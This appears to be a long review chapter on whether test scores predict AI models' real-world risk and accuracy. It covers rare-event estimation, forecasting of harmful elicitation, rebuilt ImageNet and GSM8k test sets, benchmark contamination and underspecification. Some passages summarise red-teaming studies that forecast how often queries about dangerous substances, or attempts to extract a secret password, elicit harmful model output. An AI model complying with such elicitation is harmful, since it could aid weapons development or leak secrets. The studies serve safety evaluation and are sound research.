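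Importance sampling changed the input distribution to make the target token more likely, then reweighted the results. The best-known alternative split the model's internal activations on each input into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned about 65,500 real inputs into 4.3 billion artificial combinations, enough to include some very rare outputs. The method treats the two parts as independent, although the researchers had only made sure that they were uncorrelated. Both methods did better than random sampling, and importance sampling tended to do best.

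Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found faults in both approaches on these same models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the target, so its estimate was zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method divides a rare event into stages. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in a billion can be divided into nine stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance of being reached from the one before. At each stage, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, creates variations of them, and measures what share reach the next stage. It replaces the independence assumption with a fitted description of which activations are typical, so its estimates can be wrong if that description is inaccurate.

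Which method did best depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored mistakes. Wu and Hilton had used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate q is:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities to choose the adjustment. Parulekar and Liu object that developers wouldn't know these probabilities in practice, and propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

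When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method did better than recombination on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model might cause a catastrophe may prefer that bias, while one who has to investigate every warning may not. All these results come from models with at most four layers and from artificial inputs whose distribution the researchers knew exactly, whereas nobody can specify the distribution of real users' messages exactly.

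### Cross-validation on extreme cases

Statisticians who study floods and financial crashes often care most about unusually large inputs. In *Cross-validation for Extreme Value Analysis* (2022), Aghbalou, Bertail and colleagues examined a form of cross-validation that scores models only on such cases. The evaluator ranks all cases by the size of their inputs, keeps the k largest, and averages the losses on whichever of those are in the held-out fold. The result estimates the model's risk given that a case is extreme.

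Aghbalou and colleagues proved that when k of n cases are extreme, the error of K-fold cross-validation shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. With 10,000 cases, of which 100 are extreme, this is 0.1, leaving aside constant factors, so the dataset is about as informative as an ordinary one of 100 cases. Dividing an ordinary bound, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, by the share of extreme cases, k/n, gives a weaker bound of √n/k. In this example, that bound is 1, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. Aghbalou and colleagues' proof requires independent cases from one distribution and applies to classifiers from a class with a limited VC dimension that minimise the error on their training data.

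Focusing on extreme cases helps if errors are fairly common among them, but it helps much less with the fatal doses because it doesn't add any failures to the dataset. Suppose all fatal doses occur among the 1% of patients with the most extreme measurements, at a rate of 1 in 1,000. A dataset of 10,000 patients contains 100 of these patients, and there is still about a 90% chance that none of them gets a fatal dose.

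Evaluators need another assumption to draw conclusions about cases more extreme than those in the data. Clémençon and Sabourin (2026), in *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails*, survey methods that assume "regular variation". In its standard form, once all measurements are on a common scale, extreme cases twice as large are half as common, but the proportions between their measurements have the same distribution. A classifier that uses only those proportions should then have about the same error on larger extremes as on those in the data.

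That is plausible for rainfall at several weather stations if larger storms look like scaled-up versions of smaller ones. It would fail for flood damage once the water is high enough to break through a levee. Data on smaller floods would give no sign of the change, just as the road camera's daytime pictures gave no information about the labels at night.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest test cases

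Jones and colleagues wanted to predict failures that appear only when a language model answers far more queries than its developers tested. A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time, so they measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 will almost certainly look harmless in a single test, even though its elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000.

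The largest of these probabilities tends to grow with the number of queries in a predictable way. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If the tail of the scores follows a pattern common in extreme-value theory, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

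In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
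| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries asking for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because calculating it exactly takes little compute. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

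The method can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment. That chance can be high even if each answer is unlikely to be harmful, because small chances add up over many answers.

The largest deployments in these experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test, while real ones may be millions of times larger. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue at that scale but could not check this. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, and acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

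Schwarzer and Niekum analysed why these forecasts fail. Part of the error is noise, because the ten highest scores vary from one test to the next. Another part arises because the tail of the true scores may curve above or below the line. The forecast can also be far too low if deployment contains a risky kind of input that is too rare to appear in the test, because the line then describes only the other inputs.

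They tried the method on real chatbot users' prompts that the makers of the WildChat collection had marked as toxic. The risk score was the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast of the highest score was too low. Beginning a reply with an offensive word is much less serious than helping someone make a weapon, and the prompts come from a single collection, so the result doesn't show that forecasts of other behaviours are also too low. But it does show that forecasts can consistently underestimate the risk on natural prompts, whereas Jones and colleagues' forecasts for artificial queries were more often too high.

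Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then train the model to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords.

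A more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. In a version of the experiment without safeguards, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The researchers prevented this by using only training signals that would lower a risk score. In the main password experiment, this training also reduced the highest probability of a leak.

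They also tested deployment inputs that differed from the test inputs. When they made forecasts from only the mildest type of password attack and checked them against the other types, the squared error before training rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same division of inputs reduced this error by a factor of about 59. But this training requires examples of the harsher attacks, so the method does not protect against a type of attack that nobody has collected.

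The paper shows that however close two distributions are by certain standard measures, their highest risk scores can differ by any amount once the deployment is large enough. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request. Removing all such prompts would hardly change the distribution. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of them, but a deployment of 10 billion would contain about 100.

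## Experiments that rebuild a test set from scratch

If a held-out test set measures a model's risk on the test distribution P, a second test set drawn from P should give nearly the same score. Nobody can check this directly for most well-known test sets, because the makers did not set aside a second sample. Researchers have instead repeated the collection process as closely as they could and scored existing models on the new cases. Reuse of the old test set, contamination and small differences in collection can all change the score, and these causes are hard to tell apart.

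### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. Its makers chose the pictures from 80 million that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords.

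Recht, Roelofs and colleagues describe how they built the new CIFAR-10 set in an earlier paper, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). The original classes have an odd make-up (the most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth bomber"), so they traced every original image back to its keyword and matched the proportions of the 25 most common keywords in each class. One author took the role of the students whom the original researchers had paid to label images, and chose about 9,000 candidates. Another took the role of those researchers and removed unclear images. They also removed near-copies of existing CIFAR-10 images, and ran no classifier on the new images until the set of about 2,000 was final.

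The rebuilt ImageNet test set contains 10,000 photographs from Flickr, one of the original sources, uploaded in about the same years as the original photographs. Paid online workers checked the labels, following instructions close to the original ones.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the models:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
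|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

On ImageNet, the drop in accuracy equaled about five years of progress. The best model of 2018 had the correct label among its five best guesses for 96% of images in the original test set and 90% in the rebuilt one. The winners of the annual ImageNet contest had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014. But the ranking of the models hardly changed.

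### Three possible sources of the drop

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. If P′ is the distribution that produced the new test set, then:

new error − old error = [R(f; P) − old error] + [R(f; P′) − R(f; P)] + [new error − R(f; P′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which measures adaptive overfitting, the inflation of scores that comes from reusing a test set. The middle bracket is the distribution gap, the change in risk that occurs because P′ differs from P. The last is the sampling gap, the chance error in the new test set. With 10,000 new images, chance error is at most about 1 point at 95% confidence, so it cannot explain a drop of 11 points.

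For a single model, nobody can separate the other two gaps, because the risk on P is unknown. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models and fitted a straight line to their scores, in percent:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The 95% intervals for the slopes were 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. A slope of 1.11 means that a model 10 points better than another on the old images was about 11 points better on the new ones.

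A slope above 1 counts against adaptive overfitting. Researchers built the later models after years of tuning on the same test images. If those models had scored higher because they fit those particular images, their gains would have shrunk on new images and the slope would have been below 1. Instead, the gains were larger on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was the main cause of the drop in accuracy, and that the new images were slightly harder.

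Recht and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument, which is that the slope would look the same if reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. A harder test can also raise the slope by itself, and so hide some overfitting. Suppose, as in a simple model they use to explain the straight lines, that each image has a difficulty, each model has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference. A harder test might then lower one model from 90% to 78.3% and a better one from 95% to 87.4%, so that a five-point gain on the original test becomes a gain of about nine points on the harder one. If one of the five points was due to overfitting, the better model's true accuracy on P would be 94%, and it would score 85.4% on the harder test. The gain there would be about seven points, and the slope would still be well above 1.

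Whether newer models held up better also depends on how the drop is measured. They lost fewer percentage points of accuracy than older models, but their error rates grew by a larger factor. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points, and its error rate increased by a factor of 2.8, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The random-features model lost 12.5 points, and its error rate increased by a factor of 1.9.

### How much the choice of images matters

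The clearest evidence for the distribution gap came from the ImageNet workers' votes. Each worker saw a grid of pictures and clicked on those that showed, say, a goldfish. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who clicked on it. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, with different rules for this frequency:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
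|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take only images with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

All the main ImageNet results come from the first rule, since the original images had an average frequency of 71%. But all three sets consist of correctly labelled Flickr photographs that most workers recognised, so a developer could call any of them representative. A model with 75% accuracy on the original test set would typically score about 63%, 72% or 77%, depending on the set. This range of about 14 points is as wide as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few models tuned to match it.

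### A bias in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the first rule failed to make the new images as easy to recognise as the old ones, because it relied on votes from about ten workers per image, which are a noisy measure of how easy an image is to recognise.

They explain the problem with coins. Suppose one pile holds only rigged coins that always land heads, and another holds only fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and, to match the rigged ones, picks the fair coins that happened to land heads every time. The two groups have identical records, but the chosen coins are still fair, and another ten flips would reveal it.

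Something similar happens with photographs. In an invented example, 90% of workers would select a clear picture and 60% would select a doubtful one, and clear pictures make up 80% of ImageNet, which its makers had already filtered, but only 30% of the unfiltered Flickr pool. A picture that exactly eight of ten workers selected then has an 86% chance of being clear if it comes from ImageNet, but only a 41% chance if it comes from the pool, because the pool has so many doubtful pictures that some of them get eight votes by luck. Matching pictures by their votes therefore fills the new test set with harder pictures.

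Engstrom and colleagues also worked out a simple mathematical case, in which α and β describe the shape of the unfiltered pool of images. With n votes per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new test set follows the intended distribution and the rest follows the unfiltered pool. If α and β are both 2, the share is 71% with ten votes per image and 91% with 40. The bias shrinks with more votes but never reaches zero.

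Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 new workers to vote on each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first study had found it slightly higher for the new ones. Both figures were higher than in the first study, perhaps because the new workers had passed a screening, but the workers did not know which images came from which set. The researchers also repeated the matching with only five of the original votes per image, and the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was causing the drop.

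Reweighting the new images by the 40 votes reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still noisy, and two further corrections gave smaller drops. Estimating the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time gave a drop of 4.6 points. Fitting a curve to the true selection frequencies gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

The remaining 3.6 points of the drop could have several causes. Some workers click more readily than others, which adds noise that the correction does not account for. Workers may also have changed their idea of what counts as, for example, a throne. The old images have passed both the earlier and later standards, while the new images have passed only the later one. Adaptive overfitting could also account for some of the drop.

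The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. The corrected ImageNet slope was 1.01 ± 0.09, so the true slope could be slightly below 1, which would mean diminishing returns. This doesn't show that adaptive overfitting occurred. The correction doesn't affect the CIFAR-10 slope of 1.69, because nobody matched those images by votes, but a harder test could have raised that slope too.

For anyone who wants to predict accuracy in use, the size of the effect matters more than the dispute about its causes. The people who rebuilt ImageNet had its documentation, one of its original sources and nearly the same instructions, yet noise in ten votes per image still moved the average score by about 8 points.

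### Reuse without a change in distribution

To measure adaptive overfitting alone, researchers need two test sets from the same distribution. The machine-learning competition site Kaggle routinely produces such pairs by dividing each test set into a public part and a private part, usually at random. Contestants see their public score after every submission but their private score only when the competition ends.

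Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 that measured accuracy, the average difference between the two scores was mostly within 2 points, and was positive about as often as negative. The largest of these competitions had more than 35,000 submissions, and its public and private scores were nearly identical.

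Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, who have adapted most to the public score. Roelofs and colleagues therefore looked separately at the top 10% of submissions in the four largest accuracy competitions. Two competitions showed no clear sign of overfitting. In the other two, the public and private scores differed by about 1 point, but in one of those the private scores were higher. A stricter test compared each gap with the gap that randomly dividing the same mistakes would produce, and it often found a larger gap than chance would explain. So some overfitting probably occurred, but its effect was small.

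Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps, and all five had a fault in the data. In one, the split into public and private parts wasn't properly random. Three had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 cases. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least about 10,000 test cases. At that size, the best of the first section's 1,000 guessing programs would score only about 1.6 points too high.

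*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, likewise found that public and private scores generally rise together, though with considerable variation. One possible reason for the small effect of reusing a test set is that contestants and researchers mostly try similar models, which gives them fewer chances to fit the test set by luck than the same number of dissimilar models would.

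These results support Recht and colleagues on test-set reuse, and they cover many more kinds of data. But a random division keeps the distribution the same by design, so a close match between the two scores gives no evidence about deployment. Contestants also learned only a total score for each submission, which is much less information than a language model gets when its training data include the test questions and answers.

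### A new school-mathematics test

In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 math word problems for schoolchildren. By 2024 the best language models solved over 95% of its test problems, and nobody outside the companies that built them knew how many of those problems had been in the training data. To find out, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a new set, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

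People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed a given number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

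They checked in three ways that the new problems were no harder:

- People who saw four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 new ones.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets. This is weak evidence, because such old models solve few problems of either kind.

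Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Scores fell for almost all sizes of the Phi and Mistral models, but fell little or not at all for the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time. This pattern is more informative than the uniform drop on ImageNet, because if the new problems had been harder, models with similar GSM8k scores should all have lost about the same amount.

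Memorisation probably explains part of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k problems tended to lose more points, with a correlation of about 0.6. But a model that has seen the test can still be able to solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone, and lean towards the explanation that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

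### Separating contamination from difficulty

Writing 1,205 problems by hand is expensive, so most later studies reword existing questions or have a language model write new ones. *Test of Time* (2025) reviews several of these studies and reports that scores consistently fell. However, a rewritten question can be harder than the original.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A text search suggested that 13.8% of a sample of 513 questions had leaked. When the researchers reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, the scores of six models fell by an average of 7.0 points overall, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. Those subjects also had high rates of leaked questions, which is consistent with contamination. But indirect references require an extra step of reasoning, so a model that had never seen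 the exam might also lose some points.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites MaxxBench, a test made by slightly changing the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. The model may have memorised the originals, or the changes may have made some tasks harder.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) has a better design. It compares original questions, reworded questions and newly written equivalents from four benchmarks, including GSM8k and MMLU. Besides 47 public models, it tests 74 copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, each with known extra training on one benchmark. Some copies trained on the test questions, some on paraphrases of them, and a comparison group only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions. Suppose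 the copies exposed to test questions or paraphrases lose 20 points on the new questions and the comparison group loses 5. Question difficulty cannot explain the extra 15-point loss, because both groups answered the same questions.

The study divides contamination into a part that raises all models' scores equally and a part that raises some more than others. Among the 47 public models, it found mostly the first kind, so scores were too high but the order of the models rarely changed. Recht and colleagues could not rule out this constant inflation for images. It is also the hardest kind to attribute to contamination, because a public model has no clean copy to compare it with, and slightly harder questions would lower every score in much the same way. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the results from small Llama-2 models apply to the others.

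Statistical tests for contamination have a similar problem. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried three of them on 25 models. One test compares the suspect questions with questions the model has not seen, and it gave false alarms when the two sets came from different distributions. To use it safely, an evaluator needs a second sample from the same distribution, which the teams that rebuilt test sets found hard to produce. The paper concludes that these tests cannot yet replace a record of what went into the training data.

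### Faults in the scoring

A score also depends on how answers are graded. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from public Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its own repair passes hidden checks. Experts reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% the checks were too narrow. To pass one problem, a program had to contain a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8% the checks covered features that the description left out. OpenAI picked problems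 that the model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. But it comes to about 82 problems, and a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

Contamination pushed scores the other way. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included the fact that a setting named "edit_only" had appeared in a later version of the software, and the hidden checks required that setting. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. Each could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem text for some problems. A total score can look plausible when it contains errors in opposite directions, so readers can't detect either error from the total alone.

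*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how much recalled answers inflate scores by removing the problems it identifies as contaminated. The success rates of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified then fell by up to 11.8% of their value, which would turn a score of 70% into about 62%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related test, success rates fell by up to 55.9%. Removing problems can change the mix of easy and hard ones, but the drop also appeared among problems of similar difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, it was above 20% for problems that take one to four hours and below 10% for those that take less than an hour.

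*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) looks for individual suspicious problems by comparing each problem's predicted difficulty with the actual results. GPT-5.2 had recited the fix for one problem in OpenAI's audit, and that problem turned out easier than predicted. But the difference was only about half a standard deviation, which would be weak evidence on its own.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, in which its audit had found less contamination. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

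### The level of a score and the order of the models

Rebuilt tests have preserved models' rankings much better than their scores. In *YourBench* (2025), a program wrote new versions of seven MMLU subjects from Wikipedia articles. The new questions seemed harder, but the models' average scores ranked them in exactly the same order as before. Within single subjects, the agreement was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.38.

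Someone choosing between two models may need to know only which is better, but someone who has promised a customer an error rate below 20% needs a reliable estimate of the error rate itself. In the ImageNet experiment, the best model's error rate rose from 17.1% on the original images to 27.8% on the new ones, even though the new images came from the same website and were selected using nearly the same instructions.

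## Whether test scores rank models correctly under a new distribution

When researchers rebuilt well-known test sets, most models kept their places in the ranking even though their scores fell. But the rebuilt sets closely imitated the originals, and many of the models were several points apart. Developers often have to choose between models with nearly equal scores, and the deployment distribution Q may differ from the test distribution P much more than the rebuilt sets differed from the originals.

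### Models with the same test score

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on P but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. In a population of N people, S can still catch the disease and I are infected. An infected person stays infectious for D days on average and, while nearly everyone is still susceptible, infects β people per day. The number of infected people then changes at this rate:

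dI/dt = β × (S/N) × I − I/D

Early in the epidemic, S/N is close to 1, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts show this growth rate, but many pairs of β and D produce the same rate.

A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both a disease with β = 1.1 and D = 1, which will infect about 0.4% of the population at its peak, and one with β = 0.15 and D = 20, which will infect about 30%. Held-out case counts from the same early weeks could not distinguish the two diseases. D'Amour and colleagues obtained peak forecasts that differed by orders of magnitude when they changed only the starting value of D in the fitting procedure. Epidemiologists address this with outside evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

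The same thing happens with real data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Some variants nearly always occur together, so researchers group them into clusters and use one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure, choosing different variants each time, and trained them on mostly British participants from the UK Biobank, a large British health database.

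All 1,000 scores had similar errors on British test data. Their errors on participants whom the researchers classed as "non-British" varied much more, and the rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135. A standard rule for choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on the British data, but no better on the other group.

### Changing only the random seed

Most neural networks start training from random numbers determined by a "seed". D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They tested the copies on damaged versions of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

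| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

If accuracy on pixelated images follows a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies will typically be about 11 points apart. A developer could not have picked the best copy by its ordinary accuracy, because for every kind of damage, the correlation between accuracy on the damaged images and ordinary accuracy was too weak to distinguish from zero. For ObjectNet, the rank correlation with ordinary accuracy was 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.47.

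The ordinary scores contained almost no information about which copy was better, which makes this result less surprising. The researchers compared the spread of the scores with the spread they would expect if mistakes fell on the copies at random. The spread was consistent with chance on ordinary images but clearly larger than chance would produce on ObjectNet. Even so, the copies were not interchangeable, since two of them typically gave different answers on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

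Training on more data reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model pretrained on a much bigger image collection. Their accuracy averaged 86.2% on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points, and 46.2% on images with altered contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

The researchers found a similar effect in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. They made ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the last training stage, then tested them on images from a camera type absent from the training data. AUC (how reliably a model scores diseased eyes above healthy ones) varied more between versions on these images than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of images from the new camera could not easily explain the whole difference. Two versions were about equally well calibrated on the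 four familiar cameras but differed markedly in calibration on the new one.

### Stress tests

The pixelated images are a stress test, an evaluation on cases built to probe one behaviour that the ordinary test set does not check. Evaluators can also stress-test a model by scoring groups within a test set separately, such as patients with different skin types, or by altering an input in a way that should not affect the answer and checking whether the prediction changes.

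D'Amour and colleagues used this last method on a model that uses hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors usually order a routine set of blood tests in the morning and extra ones at other times for patients who need closer monitoring. A model can therefore learn from the timing and choice of tests as well as from their results. But ordering habits differ between hospitals and may change.

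The researchers trained 15 versions that differed in random seed and one network component, and all scored about the same on ordinary test data. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to kidney injury. Performance fell, and the versions differed more from one another. For two versions that differed only in seed, the changes reversed many decisions in each, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

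Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will handle other kinds of change. In the ImageNet experiment, copies that did well with one kind of damage did not reliably do well with another. D'Amour and colleagues also analysed simplified neural networks mathematically and found that, for any one network, a small change to the inputs could roughly triple its error while hardly affecting another network with the same test error. They recommend designing stress tests around the requirements of a particular use, which requires knowing what is likely to change in that use.

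### Shortcuts that raise the test score

With underspecification, some of the equally accurate models may behave well in deployment, and the developer's problem is to find one. If shortcuts contain information that a model cannot get elsewhere, the problem is different, because the model with the best test score has to use them.

D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier of skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, such as the patient's history, in which case a model that ignores the ink would be less accurate on the test than one that uses it. But if doctors use the model to help make the diagnosis, they will not yet have drawn the marks.

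*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates the effect by adding a shortcut to simulated data. Each case has a shape, which predicts the label fairly reliably, and a colour, which matches the label with probability p. In the shifted test, the colour matches with probability 1 − p, so a colour that used to indicate one label now usually indicates the other.

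When p was 0.98, a model trained the ordinary way was right on nearly 99% of its training cases but only 14% of the shifted ones. A model that could use only shape was right on about 85% of both. On a held-out set with the original colours, the shape model should therefore score about 14 points lower than the ordinary model, although it scores about 71 points higher after the shift.

The same effect can appear in photographs. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports that, in an experiment on detecting buses and trucks, strengthening the link between colour and vehicle type from 0.75 to 0.9 raised accuracy on trucks by 4.2% but lowered a measure of detection quality for trucks by 21% on an unbiased test set. In both experiments, the researchers created or strengthened the link themselves, so the results show that a ranking can reverse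 but not how often this happens.

Fixing underspecification can lower the test score less than removing a shortcut that the best-scoring model needs. When D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, the model did just as well on ordinary test data because it had not needed that information. Removing colour from the simulated data, however, greatly lowers the test score, so anyone who chooses by test score will wrongly choose the model that uses colour.

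Developers cannot always tell from the data which features are shortcuts. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point out that a bird classifier should recognise shapes and ignore backgrounds, while a traffic sign classifier has good reason to use colour. If every bird in the dataset appears in a natural setting, both the bird and its background predict the label, so the developer has to know that the label refers to the bird. Teney and colleagues conclude that developers cannot reliably use test scores to select models for shifted data without additional assumptions like this one.

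### Accuracy on the line

Despite these examples, test scores can still help rank models under a shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a strong relationship between accuracy on test data and accuracy on shifted data in many settings. They trained more than 3,000 models, from older methods such as nearest neighbours to large neural networks. They then plotted each model's accuracy on data from a different distribution against its accuracy on held-out data from its training distribution.

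Some of their data came from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. They used three of its datasets:

- FMoW contains satellite images from around the world. Models train on images from 2002 to 2013, and the shifted test uses images from 2016 to 2018. The score is the accuracy in whichever region the model does worst.
- iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the task is to name the animal. The shifted test uses cameras that supplied no training data, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds.
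- Camelyon17 contains small images of tissue from breast cancer patients, and the task is to say whether they show a tumour. The shifted test uses images from a new hospital, which stains and photographs tissue differently.

For each comparison, Miller and colleagues fitted a straight line and calculated R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
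|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar images from another source | 0.991 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, models first trained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with random noise | 0.44 |

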